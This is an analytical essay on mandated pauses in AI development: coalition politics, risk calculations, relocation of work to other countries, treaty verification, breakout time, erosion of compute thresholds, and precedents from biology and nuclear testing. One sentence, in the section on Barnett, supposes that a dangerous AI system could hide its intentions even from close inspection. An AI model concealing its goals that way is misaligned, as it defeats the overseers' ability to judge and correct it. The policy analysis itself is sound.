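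Circumstances may have changed since Leicht wrote in March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face in July and before the heads of the largest AI companies asked for a slowdown. A frightening incident would make the coalition care more about catastrophe, which would give advocates more say over the text. It would also put legislators in more of a hurry. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger.

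### Is a bad pause worse than none?

A mandated pause could be worth having even if everything so far is true. Most laws fall short of what their first supporters wanted, and many do some good anyway. Leicht accepts this as a general rule but thinks pauses are an exception, because they depend on an enforceable treaty, which is the hardest part to get. If only the United States stops, the work starts again elsewhere, under governments that American voters and campaigners cannot influence.

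Leicht adds that the present situation is unusually favourable. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. An industry that regrouped after a pause might have none of these features. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that this argument treats a pause as a random draw from a fixed set of possible futures, so that pausing is a bad idea only because the current future is better than average. The objection is a good one, because a pause is meant to change what comes afterwards by giving people time to prepare. Still, a badly designed pause might use that time poorly and lose the favourable features as well.

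Greenblatt took a partly similar view in 2023. He thought a strict pause was best, followed by good responsible scaling policies, with a weak pause considerably worse than either. His strict pause would halt hardware progress first, then progress in methods, and finally the training of larger models, which would keep the overhang small. He wanted it to last about twenty years initially, which would require a great deal of international coordination. He gave a single company halting its own training as an example of something much worse than good scaling policies.

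If it were up to Karnofsky, governments would have imposed a worldwide pause in 2023 covering capabilities, hardware and improvements in method. The pause would have ended when developers could show how to go a little further with negligible risk, and begun again before they went beyond that point. He thought the right length for this cycle might be decades. But he feared that campaigning for it would produce a partial pause, and he was unsure whether that would be any good.

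He gave two examples:

- The U.S. Congress bans training runs above a compute threshold close to that of the best existing models. The public broadly supports the ban, and the intention is to keep it until scientists have a convincing way to put limits on the risk. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no sign of international enforcement, and no effect on hardware or methods.
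- A president imposes a pause by executive order. Enforcement is patchy, the next president from the other party will probably cancel the order, and hardware and methods continue to improve. Karnofsky thought this would be bad.

The main differences between the pause he liked and the one he disliked are that the first has public support and is likely to last. Both leave out hardware and methods. He expected a ban passed by Congress to signal strongly to other countries how serious the threat was, which would make it easier to add the missing parts later. An order that everyone expects to lapse gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and wait. He said he had very low confidence in the first judgement and that the second was also a guess.

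Leicht fears an American moratorium without a treaty, but Karnofsky would probably have welcomed one in 2023. If Karnofsky is right, a second-best policy like this can sometimes be quite good. They disagree about how other governments would respond if the United States stopped. Karnofsky hoped some would take the danger more seriously, while Leicht expects at least one to see an opportunity.

A participant in the 2026 discussion of Hubinger's proposal offered a simple way to work out when a policy backfires. Let *x* be the number of years until somebody builds dangerously powerful AI at the present pace, and *y* the number of years until researchers can align it with confidence. A policy multiplies the speed of capability progress by *c* and the speed of safety progress by *s*. Researchers are ready in time if

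*x*/*c* > *y*/*s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is four years away and reliable alignment is six. A national ban might slow capability progress to 80 percent of its present speed, because much of the work would move elsewhere, and safety progress to 50 percent, because the most careful companies would be the ones that obeyed. Dangerous AI would then arrive after five years and reliable alignment after twelve. The ban would have delayed dangerous AI by a year but widened the gap between the two from two years to seven. A tighter ban might slow capability progress to 40 percent and safety progress to only 80 percent. Reliable alignment would then arrive after seven and a half years and dangerous AI after ten.

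The participant doubted that even a global moratorium would pass this test, because rule-breakers would work on capabilities and neglect safety. Karnofsky similarly worried that badly enforced rules would lead cautious people to leave AI development while incautious people continued. The reply in the 2026 discussion was that rule-breakers would need large amounts of compute, which governments can find and control, while some alignment research is conceptual and needs very little. How well a ban does on this test therefore depends mostly on whether it keeps large amounts of compute from rule-breakers.

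Some campaigners reject this way of thinking. One considered several ways a pause could go wrong, including box-ticking regulation, military exemptions, secret projects and cheating on a treaty, and replied that these all describe a failure to get a pause, and that racing ahead could still be riskier. This is partly right, since a pause with a military exemption might well be safer than no restraint on anyone. But people who support a bill are responsible for what it is likely to do, including bad outcomes that they wouldn't call a pause.

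Another advocate of slowing AI is more pragmatic and would accept data-centre moratoriums, chip taxes, audits, liability or import tariffs, judging each by how much it slows capabilities now and how well it prepares governments to slow them later. On this view, a weak pause is a first step that legislators can build on. Karnofsky had warned that it could instead make things worse. If a ban on large training runs did not restrict progress in hardware and methods and then ended, perhaps because people felt that its supporters had "cried wolf", capabilities might advance much faster than they would have without the ban, in a more intense international race.

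A pause can also do harm if it is enforced too strictly. As methods improve, developers need less compute to train a dangerous model, so to keep a ban effective, a government has to supervise smaller and smaller computers. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, one participant thought that a permanent ban might eventually need extreme surveillance, and Belrose warned that a pause could unacceptably raise the risk of a lasting global tyranny. Leicht cites the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that a pause by the United States alone would have unconscionable consequences for Americans' rights. Reducing the other dangers can make this one worse, because closing loopholes makes a pause more intrusive as well as more effective.

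*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* recommends trying hard to be able to restrain AI when safety requires it, because even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference. But it also acknowledges that the drawbacks of the kinds of restraint actually available can outweigh their benefits.

### How bad, and how likely

Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with no new policy, 17 percent with targeted rules, 10 percent with a well-made international halt, and 23 percent with a badly made pause.

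If one in five of the pauses that governments might enact is well made, the average risk under an enacted pause is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 23% = 20.4%.

That is slightly worse than doing nothing and clearly worse than targeted rules, even though the well-made halt is by far the best policy of all. For a pause to beat targeted rules on average, the chance *q* that it is well made must satisfy

*q* > (*B* − *T*)/(*B* − *G*),

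where *B* is the risk under a bad pause, *T* the risk under targeted rules and *G* the risk under a good halt. With these numbers the break-even point is 6/13, or about 46 percent. A pause beats having no policy once *q* passes 3/13, or about 23 percent. Anyone who puts the chance between 23 and 46 percent should think that a pause is better than the status quo and should still prefer targeted rules. Campaigners who say that a pause beats carrying on as now, and critics who say that there is something better to ask for, could both be right.

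Suppose instead that a badly made pause leaves the risk at 18 percent, a little worse than targeted rules but better than nothing, and the other numbers stay the same. The pause then breaks even with targeted rules if it has a 12.5 percent chance of being well made, down from 46 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the average risk under a pause is 16.4 percent, which is lower than under targeted rules.

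The next table gives the break-even points for several values. The last column assumes that a good halt lowers the risk by a factor of only 1.2, as in the treaty forecast that Lifland has since withdrawn.

| Risk under a badly made pause | Break-even if a good halt leaves 10% | Break-even if a good halt leaves 16.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 46% | 95% |
| 20% | 30% | 90% |
| 18% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 17% | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

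Much of the argument between pause campaigners and their critics is about the left-hand column. Both sides can agree that most enacted pauses would be badly made, and on how much good a proper halt would do, yet reach opposite conclusions because one thinks a bad pause is mildly useful and the other thinks it is harmful. Critics therefore have to show both that legislators would drop the best parts of a pause and that what is left would do real damage. Karnofsky's example of a flawed but popular moratorium is a reason to doubt that it always would. The last column shows that the size of the benefit still matters, because a pause is rarely worth the risk if even a good halt would achieve little.

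The example overstates the case for targeted rules by assuming that they would pass intact, although the same legislators would write them under pressure from the same lobbies and from the AI companies. If half of the packages that pass are useless, the average risk under targeted rules rises to 18.5 percent, and the break-even point in the original example drops from 46 percent to about 35 percent. The example also treats the two policies as alternatives, although a government could adopt both.

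Nobody has a good estimate of *q*. In the 2026 discussion, one reader asked for any serious written case that a global stop was infeasible, and no one could point to one. Another participant complained that most people settle the political question in about five minutes, and that no organisation had tested messages about a pause on focus groups until 2025. Advocates also have some control over *q*. They could refuse to back any bill that leaves out hardware or a sensible resumption condition, which would make a pause less likely to pass but more likely to be a good one if it did. Leicht doubts that they would keep that much control once the larger interests had joined in.

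## What happens if only some countries pause?

The harm a badly designed pause could do depends largely on the countries that do not adopt it. The United States matters most because the leading AI companies are based there. If Congress stopped frontier development and no other government did, some of the work would continue in other countries. Its pace would depend partly on how much Chinese companies' progress relies on American models.

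### How the work could move

If Congress banned frontier training on American soil and did nothing else, researchers could be the first to leave. They would take much of their knowledge about training large models with them, and laboratories in London, Abu Dhabi or Beijing could hire them to do the work that had become illegal at home. Investors who had hoped to profit from the next American model would have reason to back those laboratories instead. The big American data centres would stay where they are, but new chips could go elsewhere. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and manufacturers there would sell to whoever was still buying. The buyers might include foreign subsidiaries of American companies, unless the law covered those too.

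Foreign developers would then catch up with the frozen American models, and eventually one of them would lead. American law would by then have little control over the most dangerous work. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Amodei has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Those evaluators would learn nothing about a stronger model in another country. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, and no government can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Leicht's argument that a partial pause can be worse than none is based on this sequence.

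A week after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* argued that democracies could lose their advantage over China if only one side stopped. It also noted that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and rapidly developed them.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an Australian Institute of International Affairs essay by the security researcher Muhammad Amir, describes two more recent cases that give some idea of how restrictions shift work elsewhere. Within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everybody, and it noted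 that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had worried officials. The chip case shows that a determined government can find substitutes, though a frontier data centre requires far more than phone chips. The Anthropic case is closer to a pause, and it suggests that stopping one developer does little good once others have the same capability.

Moving takes time, however, and few people would emigrate over a six-month halt like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, because they could expect their old jobs back before they had settled in. An open-ended moratorium would give them a much stronger reason to leave. The Senate's data-centre bill falls somewhere in between, because companies could still train in their existing data centres and researchers could stay. Its export ban would also keep American AI hardware out of countries without similar laws. But the ban would need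 the cooperation of the other countries in the chip supply chain, which might prefer to keep selling to those markets.

### Would a halt in America also slow China?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project responded to the relocation argument by arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse models and methods to steal. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far fewer resources than discovering the same abilities from scratch.

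The group estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. At their present speed, Chinese companies would close that gap in four to eight months. Taking a year therefore implies that they would advance at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed without new American advances to follow.

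The group also thinks American companies are far from secure against theft by a hostile state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may have the same capabilities almost immediately. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when a lead matters most. If China did get close to overtaking it, the United States could speed up again.

It therefore matters how much of China's progress depends on distillation, but the best-known evidence comes from two governments with a stake in the answer. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's commerce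 ministry called the accusations groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, but it also said that many AI companies use distillation. If Chinese companies do rely on it, a slower American frontier would slow them as well.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also makes catching up easier than overtaking. A model can learn a great deal from a stronger one, but much less once the two are about equal. During an American halt, Chinese companies could keep distilling the frozen models until they had nearly caught up, and would then have to do more of the research themselves. Catching up would be easier if the government required American companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests for a temporary pause, because competitors could then collect more model outputs.

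Chinese companies would also need chips to take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, Nvidia's second tier. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, but it would be odd for Chinese companies to order so few chips if they were about to take the lead by using more computing power.

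The same week, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "remote access has been curtailed". The extension closes one of the easier routes by which Chinese developers could have used an American pause to get ahead. It does much less to stop an American company or its former employees from setting up in a third country, and a pause meant to last would need separate rules for that.

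The evidence favours the AI Futures Project over its critics on a slowdown of some months, and perhaps a year, but it doesn't support an open-ended halt by the United States alone. The group says that domestic measures can probably gain a year or so at most, unless China independently adopts sensible rules, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Its argument also relies on the United States being able to speed up again in time. A president could lift an order quickly, but under the Senate bill Congress would first have to pass laws on product approval, jobs and electricity, whatever China was doing. Speeding up would be dangerous too, since American companies would be rushing to build very powerful models just when the case for caution was strongest.

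### What the two governments have said so far

Chinese officials and state media criticised the American calls for a slowdown in September. Amodei's essay asked for global pacing, but it also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance, and called for "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*).

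Donald Trump was no keener on slowing down. When asked about it, he said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins".

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Chip controls make a pause by the United States alone safer, because they keep China from using the time to overtake. They also make a joint pause harder to negotiate, because it would lock in a Chinese lag that the controls help to maintain. The United States could offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, but then it would have less protection if the deal failed.

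Diplomacy has continued, though. China's minister of state security has called for a system to manage AI security risks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a Washington summit in late September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to Bessent, they agreed in November that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

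These agreements fit Amir's argument that rivals can accept limits that help each side regardless of what the other does. Generals don't want weapons that escalate a conflict on their own, and a hotline is useful even between governments that distrust each other. A pause is different because each side gives something up and gains only if the other does the same. Neither government has agreed to limit the training of AI models.

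### What an agreement would have to verify

Amir doubts that such a limit could be checked. An inspector can look at the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". That is true of the model itself, which is a file, but less true of the chips used to train it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes only about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so governments could track who gets them and how many chips they produce.

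The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the fuller draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below the scale of current frontier models, and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

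To enforce a treaty like this, inspectors would have to establish several things:

- where the advanced chips are, including the ones that companies bought before the treaty and that nobody has tracked properly;
- whether the chips in known data centres are running finished models for customers or training new ones;
- whether anyone has hidden data centres, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute";
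- whether researchers are secretly improving training methods.

The second task is harder between countries than within one. An American regulator could put auditors inside a company and protect employees who report cheating, but a government that wants to cheat can tamper with the hardware and intimidate the employees. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends developing devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and ways to modify data centres so that they can run models but not train them. If governments wanted an agreement before these tools were ready, it thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

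A rough calculation shows why MIRI's draft sets such a low limit on unmonitored chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and developers might get 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about five years to reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations. Anyone cheating would have to link many small groups of chips, which is slow and awkward. The limit's weak point is that training methods could improve in secret. If those improvements cut the necessary compute to a sixth each year, then after two years the sixteen chips could match the five-year run in about 50 days.

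Research is also the hardest item on the list to inspect, because a few people with a whiteboard leave little trace. But testing their ideas at scale takes compute, so finding the chips also helps inspectors detect research.

### Breakout time

No inspection system catches every violation immediately, so a treaty has to leave enough time between the first violation and the disaster. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by limiting the country's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that, if it broke the agreement, it would need at least a year to produce the material for a bomb. Arms-control specialists call this period *breakout time*. A proposal written shortly before the September summit applies the idea to AI. Governments would assess a permitted model by how long a capable team would need to build a dangerous model from it, rather than by whether the permitted model is itself dangerous.

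An agreement gives useful warning if

*B* > *D* + *R*,

where *B* is the breakout time, *D* the time inspectors need to notice a violation, and *R* the time governments need to respond. If inspectors take six months and governments another six, a breakout time of ten months is too short, even if every permitted model is harmless.

This standard is stricter for AI than for uranium. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the rest, whereas a model close to dangerous capabilities can help build its successor. The last stage of development may therefore be the fastest. The proposal suggests aiming for two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that an estimated three years might really be one.

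Its author also guesses that, at the present pace, AI that can improve itself without human help is only one to two years away. If so, freezing today's models would leave too little time, and governments would have to reduce what people can already do with AI. They could order the destruction of the strongest models' weights, including those of GPT-6. But the author estimates that the best openly published models, which nobody can take back, are only about six to eight months behind the leaders. Destroying weights could therefore gain only about that much time, and limits on chips would have to provide the rest.

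An election could also end a pause before it has provided the years of preparation it is meant to provide. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal under a new president in 2018, three years after agreeing to it.

### Why a cap on training compute erodes

Many proposals define frontier AI by the compute used to train it, because compute is easier to measure than danger. But algorithms keep improving, so a fixed compute cap allows stronger models every year.

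In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California's SB 53 applies only above that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers.

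To estimate how fast a cap erodes, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then compared capability with training compute to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the work, gives the result as a roughly sixfold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability. After *t* years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

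10²⁶ / 6^*t*.

That figure is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic recommends, offsets about 15 months of progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

Other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and finds 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The higher range measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, including through improvements made after pretraining. This is close to what treaty designers need to know, which is how soon somebody with little compute can do what the leaders did with a lot. The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

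| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, developers could match today's 10²⁶ models in under three years even under MIRI's proposed cap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, would have companies publish their research because it assumes that only monitored data centres are big enough to use it. A commenter replied that the disclosure covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest, which may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶. Our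 World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the most dangerous capabilities still take that much compute, inspectors have somewhat longer than the Claude figures suggest.

The table also assumes that methods would improve as fast under a pause as they do now, which is doubtful. Many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Developers under a low cap would gain less from such a technique. Some of the catch-up rate may also come from distillation, and that part would shrink if the leaders stopped.

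Researchers need compute to discover improvements as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this into their forecasts, so that slower growth in compute also slows progress in methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

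(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a treaty cut research compute by 90 percent and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would fall to 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent of its former speed. The sixfold yearly gain would become slightly less than twofold, and matching today's 10²⁶ models under a cap of 10²⁴ would take about seven years instead of 2.6. The exponents are rough, and AI systems that do research add labour as well as using compute. A limit on the size of a single training run would cause little of this slowdown, because a company could spend the same chips on thousands of small experiments. The treaty would have to limit total research compute.

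## What do past moratoriums on technology show?

AI development might continue abroad during a pause, or the pause might collapse early or never end. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, raised the last possibility in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He noted that some past moratoriums on technology were soon lifted, such as the halts to gene splicing in 1974 and to certain virus experiments in 2014. Others, he wrote, became lasting bans, including those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning, and editing genes that children would inherit.

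### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

Barnett put the chance of a very long restriction on AI at between 10 and 50 percent, meaning laws with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, keep extending a pause meant to be short, or add rules until nobody could comply. Barnett compared the last of these to American nuclear power, where capacity has barely grown since 1990 although building reactors is legal.

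He expected the pause to be extended by default. If a law requires companies to prove that a new system is safe, they may be unable to do so for decades, because a dangerous system could hide its intentions even from close inspection. The overhang also grows with time, so officials would have increasing reason to fear the jump in capabilities when the pause ended. People who wanted to protect jobs would also have reason to keep the pause.

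Such a pause would be hard to maintain. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although most of them would gain from doing so, and a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does. Training also gets cheaper over time. Barnett calculated that if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, the usual fall in prices would cancel the increase within about a decade. He concluded that only something like a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. Because a pause would also delay medical progress and prosperity, he judged that an indefinite one would probably do net harm, and that people should not push for a generic pause that could become indefinite. He was unsure about a brief pause. He preferred compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

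One commenter objected that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule to preserve it. If so, campaigning for a pause would add very little to the risk of tyranny, and most of its benefit would come from outcomes well short of an indefinite halt. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that governments have grown for two centuries. This shows that oppressive governments are common, but not that countries would build a worldwide one to stop AI research.

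The objection leaves part of the worry in place. Under Barnett's definition, a fifteen-year pause could count as indefinite, but he thought the police state would become necessary only after several decades. A pause could therefore outlast its usefulness and then collapse without anyone setting up mass surveillance. His estimate of 10 to 50 percent also covers every route to a long restriction, so it doesn't measure how much a campaign for a temporary pause would raise that probability.

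Another commenter wanted a moratorium that would lead to permanent restrictions on unsafe systems and let developers build any system they could show to be safe. Barnett did not object to good permanent rules, but he thought "moratorium" ordinarily means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. Past moratoriums include both kinds.

### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus, but paused the work after a colleague warned that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to act.

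In July 1974 Berg's group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and researchers had ways to contain them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this voluntary moratorium as "universally observed".

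About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched precautions to risk. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. Some others required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules.

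The moratorium lasted seven months, and the NIH guidelines that replaced it have been in place for half a century. NIH only proposed a policy to supersede them in August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

The scientists who called this halt wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they also decided when to end it. NIH funded the vast majority of the work, so it could enforce the later guidelines by withholding money. Commercial hopes already caused some tension, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but there was hardly any industry to oppose the pause. Herbert Boyer, a pioneer of the technique, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976.

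In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve. After a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) allowed exceptions for urgent work and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Officials were to use the time to weigh the risks and write a framework for future funding decisions.

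NIH's pause on funding for certain gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. NIH lifted it in December 2017, on the day the health department issued its framework for reviewing such projects, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Reviewers then considered only four projects in about seven years. They approved two with changes and rejected the risky parts of the other two, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office.

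Whether an experiment fell under the pause depended on who interpreted the definition. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an NIH committee decided that certain coronavirus experiments were not covered. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful in mice with human genes, and critics still dispute the decision. An AI pause that covered only "dangerous" training runs would give whoever interpreted that word the same kind of discretion.

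Barnett counted this pause among those soon lifted, which was fair in 2023, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. Under the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), it was to last at least until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. They took more than 14 months, and the resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is a prohibition. It bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It does not yet restrict privately funded work.

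Borderline projects can go ahead if an independent body finds they fall outside the prohibition. But in July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept them all on hold until that body existed and agencies had published their guidance. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counted 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said in the article that the policy might prove too lax or too strict.

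Hubinger thinks a pause needs a resumption condition, but the 2025 suspension shows that having one may not be enough. The suspension was to end when officials wrote a policy, and they were free to write a ban. A condition protects researchers from an endless halt only if it specifies what they must show. The suspension's condition did not, and the Senate's data-centre bill has the same weakness.

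### A halt between nuclear rivals

The nuclear test moratorium is closer to an AI treaty, because rival governments had to trust each other. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the moratorium to public fear of radioactive fallout. The Soviet Union announced a halt to testing in March 1958. In August, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests, and the next day President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries carried out some last-minute tests before negotiations began at the end of October.

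The negotiators were meant to turn the halt into a treaty, but they could not agree on inspections. American officials long wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet side usually offered three and sometimes none. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The nuclear testing moratorium held from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Military leaders on both sides pressed for new tests throughout. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also mentions American worries that the Soviets were testing in secret. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks.

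The testing that followed the moratorium resembles the overhang that critics of an AI pause expect. The three powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years to 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The later figure includes underground tests, and the Berlin crisis would have raised it anyway, but the pause of nearly three years did not slow the weapons programmes for long.

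After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a partial test ban. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that detecting violations of an atmospheric ban would not require inspections, which removed the main obstacle. The treaty also let the armed forces test underground instead. American agencies began preparing larger underground tests the month it was signed, and such tests became routine. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, but the fallout from the superpowers' tests ended.

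Barnett wrote that the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty codified the moratorium of 1958, but the moratorium had covered every kind of nuclear test and had already failed. The treaty permanently banned only the tests that governments could detect from a distance and that their weapons designers could do without.

Countries adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and 179 have ratified it, but it is still not in force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The largest nuclear powers have nevertheless refrained from test explosions since the 1990s, helped by computer simulations and laboratory experiments that partly replace them. That restraint is now in doubt because in autumn 2025 Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) found it unclear whether he meant explosions.

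### Bans that lasted

Human reproductive cloning is a better example of a lasting ban. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. His bioethics commission recommended a legal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed one, but Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, and dozens of other countries have also banned it, mostly without an end date. No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

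Bans on human cloning have lasted without mass surveillance because so few people want to break them. Many people find human cloning wrong in itself, and infertile couples who want children have other treatments. If safety had been the only objection, legislators might have reconsidered the bans after Chinese researchers cloned two monkeys in 2018, but hardly any proposed doing so. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break the rules against editing inherited genes. In 2018 he announced that twin girls had developed from embryos edited in his laboratory, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

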